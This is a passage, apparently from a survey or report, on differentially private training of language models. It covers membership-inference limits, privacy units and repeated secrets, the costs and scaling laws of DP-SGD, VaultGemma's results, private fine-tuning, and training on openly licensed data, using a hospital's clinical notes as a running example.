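| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 45% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 55% | 86% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 75% |

For an epsilon of 8, the first formula gives a figure far above 100%. The 99.97% comes from applying the definition to the models for which the attack doesn't flag the note, with the two datasets swapped:

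1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

An epsilon of 2 is less protective when the attacker already has good reason for suspicion. From a prior of 50%, the probability can rise to 88%. Humphries and colleagues combined the two inequalities into a limit on advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

For an epsilon of 2, the limit is 0.76. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that the limit is tight, meaning that an attack can reach it in some cases. No lower limit can therefore hold for every private procedure with the same epsilon and delta.

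The limit on an attacker's belief can also fail when delta is above zero. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that an attack can be arbitrarily convincing if it flags records rarely enough. With an epsilon of 2, a delta of 1 in 100,000 and a prior of 10%, the paper's formula limits the probability that a flagged record is a member to about 45% if the attack finds at least 1% of members. If it finds only 1 member in 50,000, the limit rises to 62%, and at 1 in 100,000 there is no limit. This is the case in which the procedure fails and publishes the note. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) derives comparable limits for the version of the definition in which one record is replaced by another, and calculates how often they can fail when the noise follows a bell curve.

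### Large epsilons and measured leakage

With an epsilon of 8, an attack could find nearly every member at a 1% false positive rate without breaking the guarantee. This is an upper limit, and known attacks can fall far short of it. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier of retail purchases with an epsilon of 10 and attacked it with a loss threshold. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack found 7.8% of members, compared with 5% for random guessing. Even with an epsilon of 100, it found only 8.1%.

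Measurements like these set a lower limit on the true epsilon. Finding 7.8% of members at a 5% false positive rate would be impossible if epsilon were below ln(7.8 / 5), or about 0.44. The true value for that classifier is therefore between 0.44 and 10. A loss threshold is a weak attack, so a better attack might raise the lower limit, and a better calculation might reduce the upper one.

Part of the gap exists because the guarantee must hold even in the worst case, for the most revealing record in the most revealing dataset, against an attacker who knows every other record. The usual calculation for DP-SGD also assumes that the attacker sees every update, though a real attacker usually sees only the final model. Humphries and colleagues report that earlier researchers proved the guarantee tight against an attacker with this much knowledge, but consider such an attacker unrealistic.

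A hospital that trains with an epsilon of 8 and reports that attacks failed is therefore relying mainly on those tests as evidence of privacy. Its protection is partial but may be very good in practice, as it was when Aerni and colleagues tested DP-SGD on images.

### Privacy units and copies

Differential privacy protects one record, called the privacy unit, and the model's builder decides what counts as a record. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists the units that researchers have used for text, from single words and sentences to documents and everything one user wrote. Brown, Lee and colleagues consider words and sentences inadequate for most secrets, except perhaps a password that fits inside one. When Google trained its language model VaultGemma with differential privacy, the unit was a fixed-length sequence of text, so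 a longer document can span several units.

If a secret appears in more than one unit, the guarantee gets weaker. To see by how much, remove two records one at a time. The first removal changes a probability by at most a factor of e^ε plus δ, and the second does the same to what is left:

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[A(D″) ∈ R] + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · Pr[A(D″) ∈ R] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

where D″ is the dataset without both records. For k records, epsilon becomes k · ε and delta becomes

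δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Suppose the hospital protects each note with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of one in a million. For a patient with five notes, epsilon is 10 and delta is about 0.3%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. The clinical dataset that Ronaghi and colleagues used averaged 14 notes per patient. To give a patient with 14 notes an epsilon of 2, the hospital would need an epsilon of about 0.14 for each note.

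The hospital can instead make the patient the unit by combining all of a patient's notes into one gradient and clipping it, so a patient with many notes has no more influence than a patient with one. Builders often make the user the unit in federated learning, where each user's device trains on that user's own data.

Near-copies count like exact copies. If an outsider uses a patient's August note to detect the nearly identical May note in the training data, they are detecting one unit, so the ordinary limit applies. If the data contains eight similar notes, the limit on detecting that any of them is present uses eight times epsilon, while the limit on detecting a particular one of them still uses epsilon.

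Liu and colleagues observed a difference of this kind in image classifiers trained without differential privacy. When the training data already contained eight near-copies of a vulnerable image, the advantage of an attack on the exact image fell from 0.55 to 0.11. Each copy made the others harder to detect individually, but an attacker could still detect such groups. For the news articles in the same study, an attack distinguished models trained on near-copies from models trained without them with an AUC of 0.98.

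### Secrets that many people write down

Suppose somebody posts a woman's home address online to harass her, and 40 websites repeat it. If each page is a unit with an epsilon of 2, the epsilon for her address is 80. Even with an epsilon of 0.1 per page, it would be 4. Making each author a unit doesn't help if 40 different people posted the address.

An address that appears on 40 pages may still be private, because no particular number of mentions makes a secret public. Brown and colleagues reject the idea that information becomes less sensitive as more people share it. Hundreds of employees may know the number of a company credit card, for example. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for a year before they published anything. A model trained on their emails could have learned the names of suspects or sources from hundreds of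 units.

People also write about each other. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob then tells Charlie. Removing everything Alice wrote leaves Bob's message to Charlie in the data. For Alice, a guarantee that treats each user as one unit limits only what her own messages can add to the model, so it doesn't cover Bob's message about her.

Alice still has some protection. If Bob is the only person whose messages mention the divorce, his unit contains the whole secret, and the guarantee for his unit limits how much the model can reveal about it. If Alice, Bob and Charlie all mention it, epsilon triples. Brown and colleagues also found a real case in the published emails of the energy company Enron, where an employee had sent a colleague his wife's social security number. If that number appeared in only one email, a guarantee for each email would cover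 it, even though she didn't write the email.

The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many units contain the secret, and the builder usually can't count them. At the hospital, a patient's diagnosis may also appear in his partner's notes, so a per-patient guarantee has to count both people. Brown and colleagues conclude that differential privacy can protect pieces of data with clear boundaries but can't by itself guarantee privacy for text, because private facts rarely have such boundaries.

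### Records that depend on one another

Another objection, from Humphries and colleagues, is that differential privacy does not always limit membership inference, because the usual proofs assume that records are independent. The limit can fail if one patient's presence in the data reveals something about which other records are there.

In a modified version of the membership game, a city has several hospitals with slightly different patients. The referee picks one hospital at random, trains a model on its records, and takes all non-members from the other hospitals. The attacker knows how the hospitals differ but not which one the referee picked, so before seeing the model, the attacker can only guess whether a record is a member. The attacker may be able to tell from the model which hospital supplied its data, and can then flag every record that looks as if it came from there.

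The ordinary proof compares two training sets that differ only in the target record. In the changed game, learning that the target is a non-member also changes what the attacker should expect about all the other records. In the worst case, the two training sets differ in every record. The group rule then gives a limit of e^(nε) for n records. With 10,000 records, even an epsilon of 0.01 per record gives a limit of e^100.

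Humphries and colleagues tested how dependence between records affects membership inference, using small neural networks trained with differential privacy on six public datasets. In one test, an algorithm sorted American census records into two clusters, and the researchers drew the members from one and the non-members from the other. For comparison, they mixed the two groups and divided them again at random. Ordinary attacks did much better on the sorted groups than on the random ones, and dependence between records could lead to perfect membership inference despite the private training. Attacks also improved when the members came from one Texas health region and the non-members from the rest of the state.

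Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) had already answered the theoretical objection in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. They argue that differential privacy limits the causal effect of one data point on the result, whether or not records are independent. Their example is a genetic survey that includes Ada and her son Byron. Byron's data point also reveals something about Ada's genes, so the result can reflect her genes through both data points. Differential privacy still limits the effect of changing Ada's data point alone. The independence assumption is needed only for the stronger promise that the result reveals little about Ada, whether through her data point or anyone else's.

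Humphries and colleagues agree that differential privacy isn't broken. The dispute is about what counts as membership inference. Erlingsson and colleagues give an extreme case in which every training image starts with a black pixel and every test image with a white one. Anyone can then separate the two groups perfectly, however private the training was. This resembles the tests on language models in which old texts were members and new ones were not.

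The distinction between what a model learns from one note and what it learns from many matters less for patients than for the proofs. Suppose a hospital trains its model with a very small epsilon, and an outsider doesn't know which clinic supplied the notes. The model writes fluently about HIV drugs, so the outsider concludes that the notes came from the HIV clinic. If a patient's note has that clinic's style, the outsider may infer that it was in the training data. The outsider would have drawn the same conclusion if the hospital had left that note out, so the privacy guarantee for the note holds. The patient may still be harmed, and adding noise to the training wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the model is useful only if it learns what the clinic's notes have in common.

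### Private image generators with equal epsilons

Two models with the same epsilon have the same limit on leakage, but they can leak different amounts below it. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of image generator trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One was a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Only the discriminator in a GAN sees real images, so Sebag and colleagues used DP-SGD only on the discriminator, and the generator inherited the guarantee. The other was a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD throughout. Delta was 1 in 100,000 for both.

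The table gives the AUC of the membership attacks for the basic version of the GAN and the diffusion model.

| Epsilon | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Without private training, the two models leaked about equally. With an epsilon of 10, the attack on the GAN did little better than guessing, while the diffusion model still leaked noticeably. The diffusion model also produced better images, so it may have leaked more partly because it had learned more. But a second version of the GAN, which adjusted how often it trained the discriminator, came close to the diffusion model's image quality with an epsilon of 5 or 1 and leaked no more than the first version.

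The comparison is limited because Sebag and colleagues attacked the diffusion model with LiRA but used a simpler attack on the GAN's discriminator. A stronger attack might have found more leakage from the GAN. They also tested only one simple dataset.

Their explanation is that diffusion training gives heavy weight to images with little added noise, which makes the loss sensitive to small changes in the model, and that it usually takes more updates. They support this with a mathematical limit on each model's leakage, which is higher for the diffusion model. But a higher limit doesn't prove that a model leaks more, and these limits leave out the noise that DP-SGD adds. The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that builders can't compare two models' leakage by comparing their epsilons.

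### PAC privacy

Probably approximately correct (PAC) privacy adds less noise than differential privacy but gives a weaker guarantee. Differential privacy adds enough noise to hide the largest effect any one record could have on the output, whatever the dataset. PAC privacy starts with a stated list of possible datasets and their probabilities, measures how much the output varies between them, and adds only enough noise to hide that variation.

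It limits the mutual information I between the secret dataset and the output, which measures how much the output reveals on average. If a record has a 50% chance of being in the dataset, the attacker's probability of guessing correctly is at most

1/2 + √(I / 2)

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani applied this to text generation in September 2026, in their system that hides which of 128 overlapping subsets of its data is the real one. The data was a set of Wikipedia articles, each in exactly 64 of the subsets, and they fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on each subset. The system writes each token as follows:

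1. A public model selects the 200 most likely next tokens.
2. Each of the 128 private models votes for one of them.
3. If all the votes agree, the system outputs that token without adding noise, because the token reveals nothing about which subset is real.
4. If they disagree, the system adds noise to the vote of the real subset's model, with more noise when there is more disagreement, and outputs the token with the highest score.
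5. The system works out how much an attacker could have learned so far, and adjusts the noise for the next token.

When each model voted for its most likely token, the models all agreed on 83% of tokens. The strictest setting allowed each token to reveal at most 2⁻³² units of information, so a million tokens could reveal at most 0.00023 units. By the formula above, an attacker would then guess an article's membership correctly at most 51.08% of the time.

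The loss in accuracy was modest, since in that setting the system kept 74% of the improvement that fine-tuning without privacy had given. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared it with PMixED, a method that protects a model's outputs with differential privacy. When both methods were set to the same limit on membership inference, their system kept 98% of its possible improvement, and PMixED kept at most 56% of its own. Running 128 models took about five times as long as running one.

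The trade-off is a weaker guarantee, as Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani acknowledge. It holds only for the stated list of subsets and their probabilities, whereas differential privacy covers every possible dataset. It also protects only the outputs, so it would no longer apply if the models' weights leaked.

The limit is also an average over all possible outcomes. Revealing for certain whether one article is in the real subset takes 0.69 units of information. A system that did this in one of every 3,000 sessions of a million tokens each, and revealed nothing in the others, would stay within the budget of 0.00023. The guarantee alone doesn't rule this out, though nothing suggests that this system behaves that way. Under differential privacy, delta limits the probability of such complete failures, and builders usually set it much lower than one in 3,000.

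### Memorized text

Limiting membership inference doesn't necessarily stop a model from emitting private text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found this with their planted record, which contained a secret token. Ordinary fine-tuning never made the token any model's top prediction, even in a separate trial with 4,096 repetitions, so they forced the 64 models whose subsets contained the record to vote for it. With enough noise to hide membership, the system selected almost at random between the secret token and the token the other models voted for, so it emitted the secret token in about half the trials, whether or not the record was in the real subset.

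Differential privacy can prevent this for a secret that appears in only one unit, because it compares the model with one trained without that unit. Suppose a single note contains a patient's 16-digit card number. A model that had never seen the number would have about one chance in 10¹⁶ of writing it in response to a given prompt. With an epsilon of 2 and a delta of one in a million, training on the note can raise that chance to at most slightly more than one in a million. If eight notes contain the number, the group rule raises delta above 1, so the guarantee no longer limits how often the model writes it.

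## What differentially private training costs

The argument's fourth premise is that builders can train privately with acceptable drawbacks. DP-SGD takes more computation and data than ordinary training, and it usually produces a worse model. The drop in quality is large when a builder pretrains with DP-SGD, but it is often much smaller when a builder uses DP-SGD only to fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained in the ordinary way.

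### Noise and batch size

In DP-SGD, the noise added to each weight's averaged update has a standard deviation of σ · C / B, where σ is the builder's noise setting, C is the clipping limit and B is the batch size, so doubling the batch size halves the noise.

Batches have to be very large because the noise on all the weights adds up. For a model with M weights, the noise has a total length of about

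σ · C · √M / B

Google's private model VaultGemma has 1 billion weights, a σ of about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences, so its noise has a length of about 0.04 · C. With batches of 1,024 sequences and the same σ, the length would be about 19 · C. The average of the clipped gradients is never longer than C, so the noise would be at least about 19 times as long.

A model can still learn when the noise is larger than the signal, because the noise points in a new random direction at each update and partly cancels out. But training then requires smaller steps and more of them, and each extra update weakens the privacy guarantee.

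Noise is a bigger problem in wider models. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the noise in a layer, measured by its largest effect on any input, grows with the square root of the layer's width, while the clipped gradient does not grow. If a builder makes every layer four times as wide, the batch has to double to keep the same ratio of noise to signal. Builders usually save money by finding a good learning rate on a small model and reusing it on a large one, but the change in the ratio makes this method unreliable. Wang, Bu and Zhang adjust the noise and clipping on the small model so that the ratio in each layer matches the large one. The learning rates then carried over in their tests, which included GPT-2. This makes tuning cheaper but doesn't reduce the noise in the final training run.

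Larger batches also stop helping at some point. With a fixed dataset, a larger batch includes each record more often, so each update reveals more about it and the builder has to raise σ. With more records, each one appears in a smaller share of the batches, so private training needs more data as well as more computation.

### Scaling laws

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how a builder should divide a fixed amount of computation. A training run takes about

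6 · M · B · S · T

arithmetic operations, where S is the number of tokens in a sequence and T the number of updates. A builder who wants larger batches must therefore accept a smaller model, shorter sequences or fewer updates. McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels, and used the results to predict the loss for other combinations. They assumed that each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens.

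For the same amount of computation, the best private models were much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² operations, a private model should have about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary model. For an epsilon between 1 and 10, private training usually works best with 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight, compared with 20 in the common rule for ordinary training.

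Extra computation also stops helping far sooner than in ordinary training. With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, the loss hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model had 114 million weights. Improving the model further requires data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. The clinical dataset that Ronaghi and colleagues used covered 26,948 patients, so a hospital could not privately pretrain a good language model on its own records, however much it spent on computation.

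Weakening the privacy guarantee recovers less than one might expect. Even at an epsilon of 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best number of tokens per weight was closer to the number for an epsilon of 1 than to the number for ordinary training.

McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a model with 1 billion weights would take data from 1 billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10²³ operations. An ordinary scaling law for non-private training suggests that about twice as many examples would be enough for a model with 20 billion weights. These figures are extrapolations, since the experiments used batches of only 1,024 sequences and imitated larger ones by adding less noise. But Google then used a revised version of the team's scaling laws to plan VaultGemma and predicted its final loss to within 1%.

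### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The training data was the Gemma 2 mixture, 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. The privacy guarantee has an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google kept the sequences short to free computation for larger batches.

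Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each update used about 518,000 sequences, so the model processed about 53 trillion tokens in roughly four passes through the data. That is about 53,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 4,000 for the OLMo 2 model of the same size, which was trained without differential privacy, before its final stage of training.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two ordinary models, Google's Gemma 3 1B (2025) and GPT-2 (2019, 1.5 billion weights).

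| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This overstates their private model's performance on HellaSwag, where the older GPT-2 scored almost nine points higher, though GPT-2 is also 50% larger. The comparison also leaves out the extra computation that private training requires. But privacy doesn't explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which Google trained with a newer method.

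In return, the model showed no sign of memorization. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave it 50 tokens from each of about 1 million training data samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed for differences of up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some of its training text. But this test only measured extraction, and a model that passes it can still leak membership. The evidence on membership is the privacy guarantee, under which an attack can identify at most 7.4% of member sequences at a 1% false positive rate.

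### Documents that appear several times

VaultGemma's guarantee is much weaker for a document that appears in several sequences. Google gave its better sources more weight by sampling some documents repeatedly, at most seven times. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, the group rule gives an epsilon of 7 × 2 = 14. Delta becomes

1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ · (1 + e² + e⁴ + … + e¹²) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

An epsilon of 14 allows the odds of membership to rise by a factor of 1.2 million, so it guarantees almost no privacy. Google sampled documents from most of its sources fewer than three times, but even two copies give an epsilon of 4. A document of 5,000 tokens fills about five sequences, so its epsilon is 10 even without repetition.

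These figures are worst cases, and known attacks would probably achieve far less. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee informally in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*. The model essentially can't provide a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally provide one that occurs in many. They add that protecting everything from one user would be better where builders can tell which data came from which user. Builders usually can't tell this for web text.

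### More false statements

Private training limits what a model can learn from any one sequence, so it also affects how well the model learns ordinary facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private models hallucinate more, that is, present more false information as fact. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. A second model split the generated article into single claims and checked them against the real one. The FactScore is the percentage of claims that the real article supported.

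| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B is a useful comparison because it trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, although it is twice as large. The most striking result is that VaultGemma and GPT-2 did about equally well on science. The science articles date from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have. GPT-2 may have learned some of the science from older sources.

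The study also suggests a reason. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model privately, it spread its probability over more possible next tokens than a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The model still has to choose a token, so the more probability it gives to wrong names, the more often it writes one.

On many of the science topics, the privately fine-tuned model had a lower loss on the real article than the ordinary model did, but made more false claims when it wrote its own. Developers who use only loss to measure how much private training degrades a model, as in the scaling laws, may therefore underestimate the damage. The automatic checker's agreement with human judges was sometimes low, but the judges also found that the private model made more unsupported claims.

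Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, to see how often a fact has to recur before a private model learns it. Without privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with an epsilon of 13 or less the model learned none of them. These thresholds probably don't apply to larger training runs, where huge batches reduce the effect of the noise. VaultGemma learned many facts with an epsilon of 2.

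### Rare cases

Better methods may reduce these losses, but Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some of the loss is unavoidable for classifiers. He starts by observing that real data consists of many small groups, a few common and most rare. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species seen from many angles, and a dataset may contain only one picture of a particular kind.

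Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict diagnoses, and only one patient in the data has a certain combination of symptoms. Memorizing that patient's diagnosis helps with future patients if the combination is an uncommon condition that will turn up again, but does no good if it is a freak case. A single example can't show which it is, so the model must memorize both kinds to do as well as possible.

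Feldman defines memorization as the difference a record makes to the model's answer on that same record:

Pr[correct label, trained with the record] − Pr[correct label, trained without it]

He then proves that a model's expected error is at least

best possible error + τ · (expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong)

where a one-off example is the only one from its group, and τ is the average share of the population that such a group makes up. In one calculation he uses 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, with the second most common group half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs. A model that learns nothing from them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%.

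Differential privacy limits this kind of memorization directly. If a model would have a chance p of giving the right label without the record, then with the record its chance is at most

e^ε · p + δ

With ten equally likely labels, a model trained without a given example has a 10% chance of predicting its label correctly, and an epsilon of 1 limits that chance to 27% when the example is included. Above an epsilon of about 2.3, the limit exceeds 100%, so the argument no longer proves that private training lowers accuracy. The limit can be much lower for a text model, which has far more possible answers. If a model trained without a certain note would name the right drug once in 10,000 attempts, a model trained with the note, at an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, would name it at most about seven times in 10,000.

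Differentially private training also increases error more for smaller groups of people. Feldman considers a population in which one group supplies 50,000 examples and another 10,000, with equally varied cases in both. He calculates that a limit on memorization equivalent to an epsilon of about 1.8 adds 1.5 percentage points to the larger group's error and 3.5 to the smaller group's. He notes that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed such unequal losses in real private models.

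Hospital patients with unusual records tend to be the most exposed to membership attacks, so they have the most to gain from private training, but they may also get the least accurate predictions from it. Feldman suggests that a builder could use a weaker guarantee for the smaller group, but that would reduce the protection those patients need. Collecting more data from that group would improve accuracy without weakening the guarantee. In his example, the smaller group's loss of accuracy would fall to 1.5 points if it had 50,000 examples, as the larger group does.

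The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text supported Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far theoretical settings like this apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare cases also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

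### Private fine-tuning

Feldman's argument applies only when the model can't predict the answer from anything else it has learned. A model pretrained on medical articles may have already learned about a rare drug reaction before it trains on the note of a patient who had it. Many developers therefore start with an ordinary pretrained model and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on sensitive data.

Pretraining a model on web images and then fine-tuning it privately has almost eliminated the measured loss of accuracy on image classification. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, compare results on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The best model trained privately from scratch was right 39.4% of the time with an epsilon of 8, while the best ordinary model trained on the same images reached at least 86.7%. A model pretrained on 4 billion web images and then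 fine-tuned privately reached 86.8% with an epsilon of only 1.

Tramèr and colleagues doubt that such results apply to sensitive data. ImageNet consists of web images, so pretraining on other web images teaches a model most of what it needs to classify them. One web-trained model did hardly better than guessing on a medical image test before any fine-tuning. But they also cite later work in which privately fine-tuned models came reasonably close to the best ordinary ones on chest X-rays. That work didn't compare these models with ones trained privately from scratch, so it doesn't show how much the public pretraining helped.

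Text results are less favourable when the model has to learn new facts. Ramesh and colleagues used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, protecting each sequence of 512 tokens. The articles were a random sample of 20,000 plus the 355 AI and science articles used for the test, none of which were in GPT-J's pretraining data. The table shows the FactScores.

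| Fine-tuning | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private, epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private, epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

With an epsilon of 16, private fine-tuning kept about a fifth of the improvement on the AI articles and three eighths on the science articles. With an epsilon of 8, the model did no better on the AI articles than before fine-tuning. Chance could explain the small differences between the private models and the original. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model had learned in pretraining.

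How much usefulness a model loses through differentially private training therefore depends on what the builder wants it to learn. The hospital in the running example wants a model that drafts letters in the clinic's style. The hospital might lose little, because thousands of notes share that style and the doctor can supply the current patient's facts in the prompt. A hospital that wanted its model to remember rare cases would lose much more. Jagannatha and colleagues' private clinical models, which still improved at predicting clinical text, fit the first case.

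Google now promotes private fine-tuning to companies. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), one of VaultGemma's builders presented a complete method for privately fine-tuning Gemma models with JAX Privacy, the free library that Google had used for VaultGemma. He cited VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale. VaultGemma does prove that a large company can carry out such a training run, but its scores are far below those of a model that most customers would choose.

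### Private facts in the pretraining data

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Abascal and colleagues tested what this means for people whose data was in the pretraining set. They pretrained 129 small image classifiers on random halves of a dataset and fine-tuned them to sort similar images into broader categories. They then attacked each model, using the other 128 as reference models.

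The TMI attack uses the model's confidence in every category, because a pretraining image can affect answers that seem unrelated to it. For example, models pretrained on a certain picture of a dugong, a sea mammal, were more confident that it showed an elephant or a platypus, even though "dugong" was no longer one of the possible answers.

At a 1% false positive rate, the TMI attack identified 16.1% of the pretraining images after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.7% after private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 0.5. Raising epsilon to 1 made almost no difference (10.6%), which makes sense because the privacy guarantee didn't cover the pretraining images.

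Some images were in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning with an epsilon of 0.5 should limit an attack to identifying 1.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, but the TMI attack identified 8.5%. The guarantee still holds, because it limits only the leakage that fine-tuning adds. A patient told that the hospital had trained on her data with an epsilon of 0.5 would probably not realize that an earlier stage might have used the same data without any protection.

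Membership attacks on large language models are less dangerous than the experiment suggests. The attackers pretrained 128 reference models, which is impractical for models that large, and pretraining data is usually much harder to detect. TMI also identified 8.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate on a language model with 283 million weights, but Abascal and colleagues had not fine-tuned that model with differential privacy.

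Tramèr and colleagues give an example that needs no membership attack. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 0.1, and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A user called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company is fictional, but Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 can reproduce his number. He had put it in a report to the government years earlier, and the report was on the web.

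GPT-2's training data included a chat log in which several people discussed sensitive political and social topics, probably without knowing that anyone was recording them. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that builders should not call models trained on such data privacy-preserving, because people whose details leak would lose trust in differential privacy even where organizations use it properly, as in a census.

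Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm by repeating personal information that someone else put online, because it can spread the information much further. They compare this to collecting and posting a stranger's scattered personal details, which does harm even if each detail was already public. Their argument is convincing for a phone number that a model outputs unprompted to millions of users, but weaker for a fact that anyone can find with a simple web search.

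The hospital could avoid the problem by privately fine-tuning VaultGemma instead of an ordinary model. Both pretraining and fine-tuning would then have a privacy guarantee, although the model could still reveal a phone number that appeared on many web pages. But VaultGemma answers 11% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for an ordinary model of the same size.

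## Trust-first construction: choosing the data and who holds it

Here, "trust-first construction" means deciding before training which data may enter a model and whom people must trust with that data, so that safety doesn't rest on later fixes. The term has no settled technical meaning. Trust-first construction doesn't limit what the model retains from the data, but builders can combine it with differential privacy, which limits how much any entry can influence the finished model, whatever the entry contains.

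Builders can choose the data and who holds it in several ways. For each, the question is whether it hides membership from outsiders, makes membership harmless to discover, or only changes whom patients have to trust.

### Training on open data

A builder can choose to train only on text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, computer code, old books and transcripts of YouTube videos. They published the collection and used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights.

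A membership attack on Comma would reveal nothing new even if it succeeded, because anyone can download the training data and search it. The attack might well succeed, since Comma was trained on some sources up to 16 times and repetition makes members easier to detect.

This works only for text that is harmless to publish. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that publishing training data exposes any sensitive record in it. The hospital in the running example therefore can't protect its HIV notes this way.

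The hospital could ask its patients for consent, but consent doesn't change what an attacker can learn. A patient who lets the hospital train on her notes may still object to a stranger learning her diagnosis. It would help more if the hospital trained on notes from a random sample of all its patients, since an attacker who inferred membership would then learn only that someone had been a patient there.

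Outsiders also have to trust the builder's account of the data. Zingg and colleagues explain that nobody can practically check whether a large model's weights came from the published data. Retraining is expensive, and two runs on the same data produce different weights. A builder could add private records to an open collection without outsiders noticing.

### How well open-data models perform

The table compares the Comma models with models of similar size trained partly on unlicensed text. The average covers 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

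| Model | Training tokens | Average | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, shorter training | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma, longer training | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

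With equal amounts of training, the open-data models did about as well as the others on average, but much worse on HellaSwag, which tests reasoning about everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues cite research suggesting that HellaSwag scores depend on text such as personal blogs and writing about hobbies and sports, and their collection has little of it. Some of the gap may therefore come from leaving out text in which people write about their own lives.

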